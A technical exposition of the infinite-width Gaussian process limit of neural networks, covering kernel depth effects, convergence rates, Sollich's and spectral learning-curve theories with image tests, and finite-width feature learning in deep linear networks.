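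The layer-by-layer derivation is incomplete because it makes the first layer infinitely wide, then the second, and so on, whereas all the layers of an actual network are finite at once. The units of the second layer then receive the same randomly fluctuating signals from the first, so they are not independent and the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. Matthews and colleagues prove convergence to a Gaussian process when the layers grow together, even at different rates. They use a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, which applies because swapping two units of a layer leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The activation must be continuous and grow no faster than linearly, which covers ReLU, tanh and erf.

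Their theorem applies to countable sets of inputs, so it does not cover properties such as continuity. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (Bracale, Favaro and colleagues, 2021) proves that the network also converges as a continuous random function on the whole input space.

### Predicting with the kernel

Let K now be the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k₀ the list of kernel values between a new input x₀ and each training input. The labels are outputs plus noise of variance T, so under the prior they are jointly Gaussian with covariance K + T I, where I is the identity matrix. Conditioning on the observed labels y gives a Gaussian posterior for f(x₀), with

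mean m(x₀) = k₀ᵀ (K + T I)⁻¹ y

variance v(x₀) = K(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + T I)⁻¹ k₀

As before, the variance v is the amount a single draw adds to the squared error of the mean prediction m. With this kernel, v at a new input depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, which affect only m.

These formulas condition the limiting prior on the data. Showing that the posterior of a finite network approaches the same result takes a further argument, which Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) give in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the outputs at the P training inputs, so the posterior over functions is the prior multiplied by a bounded, continuous function of finitely many outputs. The posterior therefore converges when the prior does. For the posterior mean and variance to converge too, the corresponding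 averages under the prior must converge.

They also checked this by rejection sampling, which draws networks from the prior and keeps each one with a probability equal to its likelihood. From two million draws at each width, they kept 3,187 erf networks of width 1 and 8,596 of width 1,000, all with three hidden layers. As the width increased, the sample mean and covariance approached those of the Gaussian process. Matthews and colleagues used long Markov chain simulations to compare the limit with ReLU networks that had three hidden layers of only 50 units each. The two agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, a set of 100 measurements of yacht hulls, the finite network predicted better than the Gaussian process. That dataset also had the most input dimensions, six, so the agreement on the other five is weak evidence about images, which have far more. One of the simulations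 took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

A second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all the weights, evaluated at two inputs. It describes a very wide network trained by gradient descent without noise, whereas the NNGP kernel describes the Bayesian posterior. In experiments by Hron and colleagues, the two kernels gave clearly different predictions.

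### What depth does to the kernel

For ReLU with weight variance g = 2 and no biases, setting θ = 0 in the closed form gives K_l(x, x) = K_{l−1}(x, x), so each input keeps its variance from layer to layer. The correlation c between two inputs of equal norm changes to

c_new = [ √(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c ] / π

Two orthogonal inputs have correlation c = 0. One hidden layer raises it to 1/π, or 0.318, because ReLU outputs are never negative and therefore have a positive average product. A second layer raises it to 0.494 and a third to 0.605. The correlation approaches 1 as layers are added, and for large L the gap is about 44/L².

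Suppose these two inputs are the whole training set, with labels +1 and −1, noise variance T = 0.25 and a kernel scaled so that K(x, x) = 1. The mean prediction at the first input is then (1 − c)/(1 − c + T).

| Hidden layers | Correlation between the inputs | Mean prediction where the label is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.34 |
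| 100 | 0.996 | 0.01 |

With 100 layers, a typical function drawn from the prior is nearly constant, so under the posterior the difference between the two labels is almost entirely noise. Less label noise would help up to a point, but Lee and colleagues point out that all the information about the data is in the difference between K_L and its infinite-depth limit. With enough layers, that difference is too small for the computer to represent.

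Other values of g make the problem worse. Without biases, each ReLU layer multiplies the variance by g/2. After 20 layers, the variance falls to about a millionth of its initial value if g = 1 and grows 3,300-fold if g = 3. Biases keep the variance finite when g is below 2, but each layer then multiplies the gap between the correlation and 1 by about g/2, so the gap shrinks exponentially with depth.

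For a general smooth activation whose variance has settled, a small gap 1 − c is multiplied at each layer by

χ = g ⟨σ′(u)²⟩

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. With tanh, χ below 1 gives an ordered phase, in which all inputs end up perfectly correlated. In the chaotic phase, where χ exceeds 1, even nearly identical inputs drift apart until every pair of distinct inputs has the same correlation, somewhere below 1. Neither kind of kernel is any use for prediction at great depth, since a new input is equally similar to every training example. On the critical line between the phases, χ = 1 and the decay is slower than exponential. That is why the prior variances g and b of a deep network need tuning.

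Lee and colleagues tested Gaussian processes over a grid of weight and bias variances and found the highest accuracy near the critical line. Accuracy fell more steeply away from this line for deeper kernels. Depth need not reduce accuracy if the variances are well chosen. For example, the best tanh kernel they found for learning from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes) had 50 layers.

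### How fast the limit sets in

With one hidden layer, the distance between the output's distribution and its Gaussian limit is of order 1/N, even though the output's variance for given hidden weights fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√N. The average of that variance is exactly K(x, x), so the effects of upward and downward fluctuations cancel to first order. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, prove the 1/N rate at any fixed depth for the output at a single input, with a matching lower bound. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

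For several inputs at once, they prove only a rate of 1/√N and conjecture 1/N. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, prove the 1/N rate when the kernel matrix is invertible, and give an explicit bound on the distance between the two posteriors. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, goes beyond Gaussian weights, proving a rate of 1/√N for independent weights of almost any distribution with enough finite moments. The limit still holds if the depth grows with the width, but no faster than (log N)^(1/3). For networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the distance to a Gaussian process at every training time by a negative power of the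 width.

Bounds on the whole random function are harder to get. Favaro and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks as N^(−1/8), which is still about 0.3 at N = 10,000, ignoring constants. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) improves the rate to 1/√N, but only for networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations.

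In most of these results, the constant depends on the set of inputs, often in a way that nobody has worked out. Wiederhold and colleagues work it out for polynomial activations, and their bound on the total distance over P inputs grows like √(P/N). The bound is informative only when N is much larger than P. The error per input does not grow with P, but the total is more relevant here because Bayesian regression fits all P labels jointly. Since an upper bound can be loose, this one does not prove that the Gaussian process fails when P is comparable to N.

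### Why the hidden layers do not adapt

The reason it does fail is clearer from a calculation by Helias and colleagues, which keeps track of P and N separately. For a network with one hidden layer, define the P × P matrix

C = (g/N) Σᵢ σ(hᵢ) σ(hᵢ)ᵀ

where σ(hᵢ) lists the outputs of hidden unit i on the training inputs. C is the kernel that the network's actual hidden units produce, and its prior average is the NNGP kernel K. Given C, the network's outputs are exactly Gaussian with covariance C. The posterior probability of C is therefore proportional to

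exp{ −N γ(C) − ½ yᵀ(C + T I)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(C + T I) }

The function γ comes from the prior. It is zero at C = K and positive elsewhere, and it is multiplied by N because C is an average over N independent units. The other two terms measure how well C explains the labels, and they grow only in proportion to P. If N goes to infinity with P fixed, the prior term dominates and C stays at K whatever the labels are, so the hidden layer represents the inputs the same way for every task.

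A rough estimate shows when this stops being true. Changing the overall scale of C by a small fraction δ worsens the first term by about Nδ² and improves the others by at most about Pδ, so the best δ is around P/N. With 10 examples and 10,000 hidden units, the kernel shifts by about 0.1%. With as many examples as hidden units, the shift is of order one, and a theory of that regime has to determine C along with the predictions. A separate, exact limit comes from the rank of C, which is at most N because C is a sum of N rank-one matrices. Once P exceeds N, C cannot be inverted, while the ReLU kernel matrix K usually can, so C cannot be close to K in every direction.

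A network's output can change by an amount of order one without a noticeable change in any single weight, because it is enough for each of the N output weights to move by about 1/√N in the right direction. Hron and colleagues prove that the posterior distribution of the weights converges to the prior as the network widens. They caution that we can conclude little from this about any particular finite network, since the number of weights changes along the sequence of networks.

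Infinite width alone does not freeze the kernel. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, divide the output by a further √N, which is the mean-field scaling, and multiply the loss by N, which amounts to a temperature of 1/N. They use large-deviation theory, which gives the exponential rate at which the probabilities of unusual outcomes shrink as N grows. With their scaling the data term carries the same factor N as the prior term, and the posterior concentrates on the kernel C that minimises

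γ(C) + ½ yᵀ(C + I)⁻¹y

They prove that this kernel differs from K whenever any label is nonzero, even as N goes to infinity with P fixed. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer and moderate width, the resulting predictions were accurate, including for the non-Gaussian tails that the NNGP limit misses.

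## What learning curve does the Gaussian process limit predict?

The posterior formulas for a Gaussian process contain the inverse of a P × P matrix that differs for every dataset, and nobody has found an exact average over datasets for a general kernel. Theorists therefore use an approximation that depends only on the kernel's eigenvalues. It applies to the NNGP kernel of a very wide network in the same way as to any other kernel.

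### Eigenvalues and eigenfunctions

Suppose the inputs come from a distribution p(x). An eigenfunction φ of the kernel K, with eigenvalue η, satisfies

∫ K(x, x′) φ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = η φ(x)

The average of φᵢ(x) φⱼ(x) over inputs is zero for two different eigenfunctions, and we can scale each eigenfunction to have mean square 1. The kernel is then

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′)

A random function f from the Gaussian process is a sum of modes, f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ φᵢ(x), where the coefficients cᵢ are independent Gaussians whose variances are the eigenvalues ηᵢ. Gaussian process regression is therefore linear regression with the values φᵢ(x) as inputs, usually infinitely many. The eigenvalues add up to the average prior variance of f(x), which is the error before training on any data.

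Kernels that produce rough functions have slowly decaying eigenvalues, because such functions take many modes to describe. The eigenvalues also depend on the input distribution p(x), so the same architecture's kernel has different eigenvalues on photographs than on random noise.

### Sollich's equation

A Bayes-optimal student learns a target function drawn from the Gaussian process with kernel K, using labels with noise of variance T. In the late 1990s Peter Sollich found an equation for ε, the average squared error of the student's mean prediction. The derivation below follows Sollich and Halees's *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*.

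Let G be the posterior covariance matrix of the coefficients cᵢ. Since the eigenfunctions are orthonormal, the error for a given dataset is the trace of G. A new example at input x changes G by exactly

−G φ φᵀ G / (T + φᵀ G φ)

where φ is the list of values φᵢ(x). The denominator is the variance of the new label given all the earlier ones.

The approximation is to average the numerator and the denominator separately and to treat P as a continuous variable. The average of φ φᵀ is the identity matrix, so

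dε/dP = −⟨tr G²⟩ / (T + ε)

This equation is not closed, because it contains the trace of G² as well as ε. Sollich's trick is to add a number v to every inverse prior variance 1/ηᵢ. Differentiating ε with respect to v gives −⟨tr G²⟩, and therefore

∂ε/∂P = (1/(T + ε)) ∂ε/∂v

One more example lowers the error as much as an increase of 1/(T + ε) in v would. It follows that P examples at v = 0 leave the same error as no examples at v = P/(T + ε). With no examples the error is Σᵢ 1/(1/ηᵢ + v), and so

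ε = Σᵢ 1 / ( 1/ηᵢ + P/(T + ε) )

Each term is the posterior variance of a single weight with prior variance ηᵢ after P measurements, each with noise variance κ = T + ε. For each mode, this noise is the label noise T plus the student's remaining uncertainty ε about the function, most of which comes from the other modes.

The approximation is poor when there is only one mode, because no other modes contribute that extra noise. For the one-weight network of the first section, the equation gives an error of 0.39 at P = 1 and 0.075 at P = 4, while the exact values are 0.20 and 0.059.

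### An example with eigenvalues 1/j²

Let the eigenvalues be 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with no label noise. The error starts at π²/6, or 1.645. The equation becomes

ε = Σⱼ 1/(j² + P/ε)

This sum has a closed form, and except at very small P the solution is

ε = π² P / (2P + 1)²

The error is 0.224 at P = 10 and 0.0244 at P = 100. For large P, replacing the sum with an integral over j gives ε ≈ (π/2) √(ε/P), so ε ≈ π²/(4P), or about 2.47/P.

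Label noise changes the power of P with which ε decays. Once ε is well below T, the effective noise κ is close to T, and the same integral gives ε ≈ (π/2) √(T/P). With T = 0.01, solving the full equation gives ε = 0.232 at P = 10, 0.0320 at P = 100 and 0.00170 at P = 10,000. Without noise, ε would be 0.00025 at P = 10,000.

For eigenvalues that fall like j^(−r), the error falls like P^(−(r−1)) while the error is well above T, and like (P/T)^(−(r−1)/r) once it is well below T. Sollich and Halees describe each example in the early phase as reducing the uncertainty around its own input, so the error depends on how much of the input space these regions of reduced uncertainty cover. Later the regions overlap everywhere, and further examples mostly average out the noise.

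### Bounds and rival approximations

Manfred Opper and Francesco Vivarelli proved a lower bound on the error that has the same form as Sollich's equation, with T in place of T + ε. The bound is tight when the noise is large. In the example with T = 0.01, it is 0.00157 at P = 10,000, close to the 0.00170 above, but at P = 10 it is 0.049, compared with 0.232. Without noise, the bound is zero for every P and therefore useless.

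An older lower bound, by Charles Micchelli and Grace Wahba, is the sum of all eigenvalues after the first P. This is the error that would remain if each measurement revealed one coefficient exactly, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue. In the noiseless example the bound is 0.095 at P = 10, less than half the error that Sollich's equation predicts for random inputs. Leszek Plaskota extended the bound to noisy labels.

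Sollich and Halees compared these bounds with simulations of up to 300 examples in one, two and four input dimensions, using one kernel that produces very rough functions and one that produces very smooth ones. Sollich's equation came closer to the simulated curves than any bound did. It usually lay slightly below them, but in four dimensions with Gaussian inputs and noise variance 0.001, it lay above the simulated curve at small P, so it is not a lower bound. They also calculated that the correction for treating P as continuous is around 1% or less. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from averaging the numerator and denominator separately.

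Dörthe Malzahn and Opper derived learning curves from the partition function, using a Gaussian variational approximation. They got Sollich's equation when the average error is the same at every input. When the average error varies between inputs, they got a more complicated equation, which is consistent with Sollich's equation fitting less well for Gaussian inputs.

### A fixed target

A collection of photographs comes with one particular labelling, which nobody drew from a Gaussian process. Let the target be a fixed function Σᵢ cᵢ φᵢ(x), let s be the true variance of the label noise, and let T be the value the learner assumes. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the error of the mean prediction for noiseless labels in two ways, by extending Sollich's method and by the replica method, and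 the results agreed. The version with noise is in Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*:

E = [ Σᵢ cᵢ² ( κ/(κ + Pηᵢ) )² + γ s ] / (1 − γ)

γ = Σᵢ P ηᵢ² / (κ + Pηᵢ)²

κ = T + Σᵢ κ ηᵢ / (κ + Pηᵢ)

The error E is measured against the noise-free target. Dividing the top and bottom of each term in the last sum by κηᵢ gives 1/(1/ηᵢ + P/κ), so the sum is Sollich's ε and κ = T + ε. Both theories therefore use the same equation for κ, which involves the kernel, the inputs and T but not the target.

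The two results also give the same error if we average over targets from the prior and set s = T. The averaging replaces each cᵢ² with ηᵢ, and the formula for E then reduces to ε. For a particular target, E can be larger or smaller than ε. The average posterior variance is ε for every target, so a single draw from the posterior has error E + ε.

### Why modes with large eigenvalues come first

Averaged over datasets, the prediction recovers a fraction Pηᵢ/(κ + Pηᵢ) of mode i. This fraction passes one half when P reaches κ/ηᵢ, so modes with larger eigenvalues reach that point at a smaller P. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, explain this preference for larger eigenvalues in terms of linear regression. A feature with a large scale needs only a small coefficient to fit the data, so a method that keeps coefficients small uses that feature first.

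The effect is strong in the noiseless example with eigenvalues 1/j². For a target consisting of a single mode, we can divide the error by the error of predicting zero everywhere. At P = 10, the formula gives a ratio of 0.0009 for mode 1, 0.52 for mode 7 and 1.54 for mode 20. At P = 100, the ratio for mode 20 falls to 0.016.

An error of 1.54 is higher than the error with no data. The regression fits the ten labels mainly with low modes, which match the target at the training inputs but not elsewhere. A Bayes-optimal student's error, averaged over targets drawn from its prior, can't rise with more data, but a target made entirely of mode 20 is far from typical of this prior.

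Canatar and colleagues use this ordering to compare tasks that share the same kernel and inputs. If one target has a larger share of its power in the first k modes than another for every k, its noiseless error is a smaller fraction of its starting value at every P. Comparing two kernels on one task also requires their eigenvalues.

The same formula gives power laws. If cᵢ² falls like i^(−a) and ηᵢ like i^(−b), Bordelon and colleagues find that the error for noiseless labels falls like P^(−m) at T = 0, where m is the smaller of a − 1 and 2b. At a fixed positive T, the exponent is m/b instead. Making the target smoother than functions typical of the prior therefore raises the exponent at T = 0 only up to 2b.

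### Learning in stages

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions of a fully connected network's kernel are polynomials called spherical harmonics. About d^k/k! of them have degree k, and these all have the same eigenvalue, of order d^(−k). The learner thus needs about d examples to learn the linear part of the target, d²/2 for the quadratic part and d³/6 for the cubic part. In 100 dimensions these numbers are 100, about 5,000 and about 170,000.

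A simpler model describes what happens within one stage. Suppose there are M modes, all with eigenvalue 1/M, and a target with total power 1. Write α for P/M. At T = 0 the formula reduces to

E = 1 − α + sα/(1 − α) for α < 1

E = s/(α − 1) for α > 1

Without label noise, the error falls linearly to zero at α = 1, where there are as many examples as unknown coefficients. With noise, the error diverges at that point because the learner has just enough coefficients to fit every label, including the noise. For s = 0.1, the error rises from 0.6 at α = 0.5 to 1.0 at α = 0.9, even though the learner has nearly twice as much data.

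The peak disappears if the learner assumes the right amount of noise. At α = 0.9 and T = 0.1, the error is 0.32 instead of 1.0. Canatar and colleagues find that T = s is best at every α in this model. This is also the Bayes-optimal temperature, since the target has as much power per mode as the prior assigns.

On the sphere, the modes of higher degree affect the current stage in two ways. Their eigenvalues add to the effective value of T, so even a learner with T = 0 behaves as if it allowed for some noise in its labels. The part of the target in these modes adds to the effective label noise, because the learner can't yet predict it. Each stage can have a peak, whose size depends on how these two additions compare. Bordelon and colleagues saw the stages in regression with a Gaussian kernel on 20-dimensional Gaussian data, which has the same kind of grouped eigenvalues. The error dropped sharply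 near P = 20 and P = 210, the numbers of linear and quadratic modes, but a larger T made the drops more gradual.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

The replica derivation requires the distribution of the student's misfit on a random example, Σᵢ (cᵢ − ĉᵢ) φᵢ(x), where the ĉᵢ are the learned coefficients. Canatar and colleagues treat this sum as Gaussian. The learning curve then depends on the features φᵢ(x) only through their means and covariances, so replacing them with Gaussian random variables with matching means and covariances would not change it. Researchers call this Gaussian universality. It is plausible when many modes contribute and none dominates, as in a central limit theorem, but the φᵢ(x) may depend strongly on each other because they are all functions of the same x.

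The eigenvalues 1/j² allow an exact check. They belong to a Brownian bridge, a continuous random walk on the interval from 0 to 1 that is pinned to zero at both ends, if the walk has variance π² per unit length and the inputs are uniform. The eigenfunctions are √2 sin(πjx). Without label noise, each example pins the walk at one more point, and the uncertainty between two neighbouring points depends only on the gap between them. A gap of length g contributes π²g²/6 to the error. With P random points there are P + 1 gaps, whose squared lengths average 2/((P + 1)(P + 2)), and so the exact learning curve is

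ε = π² / (3(P + 2))

Sollich's equation correctly predicts the 1/P law, but it gives a constant of π²/4 instead of the true π²/3. Its prediction is 18% too low at P = 10 and 24% too low at P = 100.

Sollich and Halees constructed a more extreme case. Their inputs come from a discrete set of points, and the function values at different points are independent, so an example gives information only about its own input. By choosing how often each point occurs, they could match any set of eigenvalues. With eigenvalues 1/j², equal prior variance at every point and no noise, the exact error falls only like 1/√P.

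| Curve for eigenvalues 1/j², no noise | P = 10 | P = 100 | Large P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sollich's equation | 0.224 | 0.0244 | 2.47/P |
| Brownian bridge, exact | 0.274 | 0.0323 | 3.29/P |
| Independent points, exact | 0.347 | 0.113 | 1.14/√P |
| Micchelli–Wahba lower bound | 0.095 | 0.0100 | 1/P |

For the independent points, each eigenfunction is zero at every input but one, so its distribution over inputs is very far from Gaussian. Sollich and Halees conclude that no useful upper bound on the learning curve can depend on the eigenvalues alone. Eigenfunctions are usually closer to Gaussian when the inputs have many dimensions, because a typical eigenfunction then combines many input coordinates.

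Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, point out that statisticians have also derived essentially the same formula for linear regression. For a kernel on real data, no one has yet proved that the actual features can be treated as Gaussian.

### A field-theory derivation

In *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020) reach similar results with an expansion that can, in principle, go beyond Gaussian features. They treat the function f as an elastic membrane. The prior sets its stiffness, and each example ties it to a label with a spring of strength 1/T. To simplify the average over datasets, they draw the number of examples from a Poisson distribution with mean P, which makes little difference when P is large. They then use replicas and expand in powers of 1/P.

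At leading order, the average prediction recovers a fraction ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + T/P) of mode i, which is the replica result with κ replaced by T. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the next term in the expansion equals the change in this fraction when T increases by Σᵢ 1/(1/ηᵢ + P/T), the Opper–Vivarelli bound. The expansion therefore starts the same way as an iterative solution of Sollich's equation from ε = 0. For other input distributions, the correction also contains averages of products of four eigenfunctions. These averages are the first quantities in the expansion that differ between real and Gaussian features, and Sollich and Halees had found no way to include them in their method.

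The expansion breaks down at T = 0, where the leading term implies that one example is enough to recover the whole target. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by writing the kernel as a power series in x·x′ and cutting it off at degree r. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly orthogonal, so high powers of x·x′ are almost zero unless the points coincide. The discarded terms contribute almost nothing to the kernel matrix except a constant on its diagonal, which has the same effect as raising T.

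They tested this with the neural tangent kernel of a four-layer ReLU network, on inputs in 50 dimensions. The series up to r = 3 leaves an effective noise of 0.018. At P = 1,000, the leading formula then predicts that the learner recovers over 99% of the linear part of the target but only about a quarter of the quadratic part. With the correction included, the predicted curves closely followed exact kernel regression for both a quadratic target and the non-polynomial target |w·x|. The learning curves in this test came from the kernel, not from trained networks.

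### Tests on images

To use the formula on a real dataset, Bordelon and colleagues treated 8,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as the entire population of inputs. They computed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the 8,000 × 8,000 kernel matrix and expanded the labels in those eigenvectors. The predicted curve matched the learning curve of regression with the tangent kernel of a three-layer network on random subsets of the images.

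Canatar and colleagues applied the same procedure to more tasks. Telling 0s from 1s takes fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s, and the theory reproduced both learning curves, each averaged over 50 random training sets. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for the two pairs of digits, but the labels for 0s and 1s have more of their power in the top modes, which explains the difference. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST and CIFAR-10 also had similar eigenvalues, but label power accumulated much more slowly for CIFAR-10. Adding label noise of variance 0.5 produced a peak in the measured error on both datasets, as the theory predicted. The peak came entirely from variation between training sets.

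On real images, these tests support the average over datasets, including its Gaussian approximation. The eigenvalues and coefficients come from all the images and labels, including those held out from training, so the tests aren't forecasts. The population also includes the training images, which matters once P is a sizeable fraction of the population.

Karkada and colleagues need much less information about the inputs. They never build a kernel matrix, and start instead from the covariance matrix of the raw images. Let ν₁, ν₂, … be the variances of the data along its principal directions. For inputs of typical length, the kernel is a power series in x·x′, and A_k stands for k! times the coefficient of degree k. Their proposal is that the eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, the natural orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data, with eigenvalues

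η = A_k ν₁^(k₁) ν₂^(k₂) ⋯, where k = k₁ + k₂ + ⋯

Here kᵢ is the degree of the polynomial along direction i. If A₁ and A₂ are equal, a quadratic function along a direction of variance 0.1 has the same eigenvalue as a linear function along a direction of variance 0.01, so the model learns both at about the same P. On a sphere, by contrast, it learns every linear function before any quadratic one.

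Karkada and colleagues prove the eigenvalue formula for Gaussian data in two limits, a very wide Gaussian kernel and a power series whose coefficients fall off very fast. Working at the same time, Arie Wortsman and Bruno Loureiro proved upper and lower bounds on the eigenvalues that agree with the formula. For real images, the support for the formula is empirical. Combined with the formula for E, it predicted learning curves on ImageNet, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic dataset in the style of CIFAR-10. The targets included artificial polynomials and actual class labels. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the theory also predicted the number of examples needed to reduce the error to 0.5, including the constant factor as well as the power law. The target's coefficients must still be obtained from the labels, and slight departures from Gaussian data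 make the Hermite polynomials no longer exactly orthogonal, so Karkada and colleagues orthogonalise them on the data first.

The method did worse as the data became simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, because the distribution along each coordinate became less Gaussian. It also fails when the power series falls off too slowly. For ReLU kernels, the coefficients A_k eventually grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues increase without limit. Cutting off the series, usually between degree 5 and degree 10, gave good results when the variance of the images was spread over many directions. The method assumes Gaussian data, while the formula for E assumes Gaussian features, and either assumption could fail without the other.

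### Tests on very wide networks

Several of these papers also trained networks by gradient descent and compared them with the theory for the neural tangent kernel at T = 0. None sampled a Bayesian posterior, but the formula for E is the same for both kernels. Bordelon and colleagues found close agreement for a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units and inputs in 30 dimensions, and for a four-layer network with only 500 units in each hidden layer. In the deeper network, the error on the quadratic part of the target began to fall only after about 200 examples, and the error on the degree-4 part did not fall in the range they tested. A network trained on the 8,000 MNIST images also followed the predicted curve.

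Cohen and colleagues trained 23 networks with one hidden layer of 16,384 units on 1,000 points in ten dimensions, varying the prior variances of the weights and biases. For a standard choice of variances, the predicted and measured errors were both 0.307. For the variances that minimised the predicted error, the prediction was 0.110 and the network's error was 0.078, by far the lowest of the 23. The exact average error for kernel regression with these variances was 0.141, so the formula's prediction was about a fifth too low. The network's error was lower still, partly because all the networks shared a single training set, and errors on one set can differ from the average.

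Even extremely wide networks can depart from the predicted learning curve. Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target in 25 dimensions. Its error followed the curve up to a certain P and then diverged, while exact regression with the kernel stayed on the curve. They attribute the gap to the network's finite width.

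## What changes when width and the number of examples grow together?

In the proportional regime, unlike in the Gaussian process limit, the labels influence the hidden layers because the number of examples P and the width N go to infinity together, with the load α = P/N held fixed. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the theory summarizes this influence with a single number q, which multiplies the NNGP kernel. The calculation is exact for linear hidden units, and the nonlinear theory gives the same equation.

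### Linear networks, one layer at a time

A deep network with σ(u) = u can represent only linear functions of its input. But its output contains products of weights from different layers, so the posterior over the weights is not Gaussian and Z is hard to compute. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, computed Z by integrating out the layers one at a time, starting from the output.

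The integral over the output weights is Gaussian for any activation. It leaves the same two data terms as the calculation by Helias and colleagues. These terms depend on the other weights only through C, the kernel that the last hidden layer produces for those weights. With linear units, integrating over the weights feeding that layer gives the same two terms, but with C now the kernel of the layer below, multiplied by a scalar u. Repeating this step down the network eventually leaves only the inputs. The scalar is an integration variable, but its integral concentrates on a single value when P and N are large.

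A quicker route to the same result also works at finite size. Take one hidden layer and hold the output weights fixed. The output is then a weighted sum of the independent Gaussian weights Wᵢⱼ, so the outputs at all inputs are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is uK, where K = g² x·x′/d is the NNGP kernel and

u = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ²/g

is the average of N squared standard Gaussians. A finite linear network is therefore a Gaussian process with a random overall scale. The variable u has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/N), which is 14% at N = 100. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks*, prove the general version. With L hidden layers, the covariance is u₁u₂⋯u_L K, where the L factors are independent and each has the distribution of u. With D outputs, each factor becomes a random D × D matrix.

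Given u, the labels are Gaussian with covariance uK + T I, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior of u for one hidden layer:

p(u | data) ∝ u^(N/2 − 1) exp{ −½ [ Nu + yᵀ(uK + T I)⁻¹y + ln det(uK + T I) ] }

This is exact for every P, N and T, and replaces an integral over more than Nd weights with an integral over one variable.

### The equation for q

At T = 0, and with P no larger than d so that K has an inverse, the data enter only through P and the number

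s = yᵀK⁻¹y / P

For large N, the posterior of u is then proportional to exp{−N S(u)/2}, with the action

S(u) = u − ln u + α( ln u + s/u )

The first two terms come from the prior and the other two from the data. When α is zero, the minimum is at u = 1, which is the Gaussian process limit. At a fixed positive load the minimum is usually somewhere else, and the factor N concentrates the posterior there. Setting the derivative of S to zero gives

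q² − (1 − α)q − αs = 0

q = ½ [ 1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αs) ]

With as many examples as hidden units, α = 1 and the equation becomes q² = s, so q = 0.5 for s = 0.25 and q = 2 for s = 4. The exact posterior average of u approaches these values as N grows. With 10 examples and 10 hidden units, it is 0.548 for s = 0.25 and 2.05 for s = 4. With 100 of each, it is 0.505 and 2.005.

The effect on predictions is simple. For a given u, the mean prediction at T = 0 is u k₀ᵀ(uK)⁻¹y, and u cancels. The variance is proportional to u. The error of a single posterior draw is therefore

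ε_test = ( y₀ − m(x₀) )² + q v(x₀)

where m and v are the mean and variance that the Gaussian process predicts. Finite width helps only if q is below 1, which happens exactly when s is below 1. Even then it helps only single draws. Anyone who predicts with the posterior mean gets the same error at every width.

The quantity s measures how large the labels are relative to the prior. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix K contributes the labels' squared coefficient along it divided by its eigenvalue, which is the variance under the prior in that direction, and s is the average of these ratios. If the labels are drawn from the Gaussian process, s is exactly 1 on average, so finite width typically makes no difference. s is lower when the labels are small compared with typical outputs under the prior. Label noise raises s, sometimes by a lot, because noise has components along eigenvectors with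 tiny eigenvalues.

A Gaussian process with kernel qK would make the same predictions as the finite network. In this setting, adapting to the data therefore amounts to choosing the scale of the prior, which a statistician could also do by hand. At positive temperature the mean prediction does depend on width, but only as if the temperature had changed from T to T/q:

m(x₀) = k₀ᵀ ( K + (T/q) I )⁻¹ y

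Here q minimises the full exponent above instead of the zero-temperature action.

### Deeper and narrower linear networks

For L hidden layers of equal width, all the factors u₁, …, u_L concentrate on the same value q, which now satisfies

1 − q = α( 1 − s/q^L )

and the variance is multiplied by q^L. At α = 1 the solution is q^L = s^(L/(L+1)). For s = 4, one hidden layer doubles the variance, two multiply it by 2.52 and ten by 3.53. For weight variance g = 1, the NNGP kernel of a linear network doesn't change with depth, so s stays the same and the multiplier approaches s as layers are added.

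As with ReLU, other values of g make the output variance of an infinitely wide network vanish or explode with depth. Li and Sompolinsky found that a finite load can prevent this. If g(1 − α) is below 1, the data make the posterior variance tend to a finite limit as layers are added. For g = 1.5, half as many examples as hidden units is enough.

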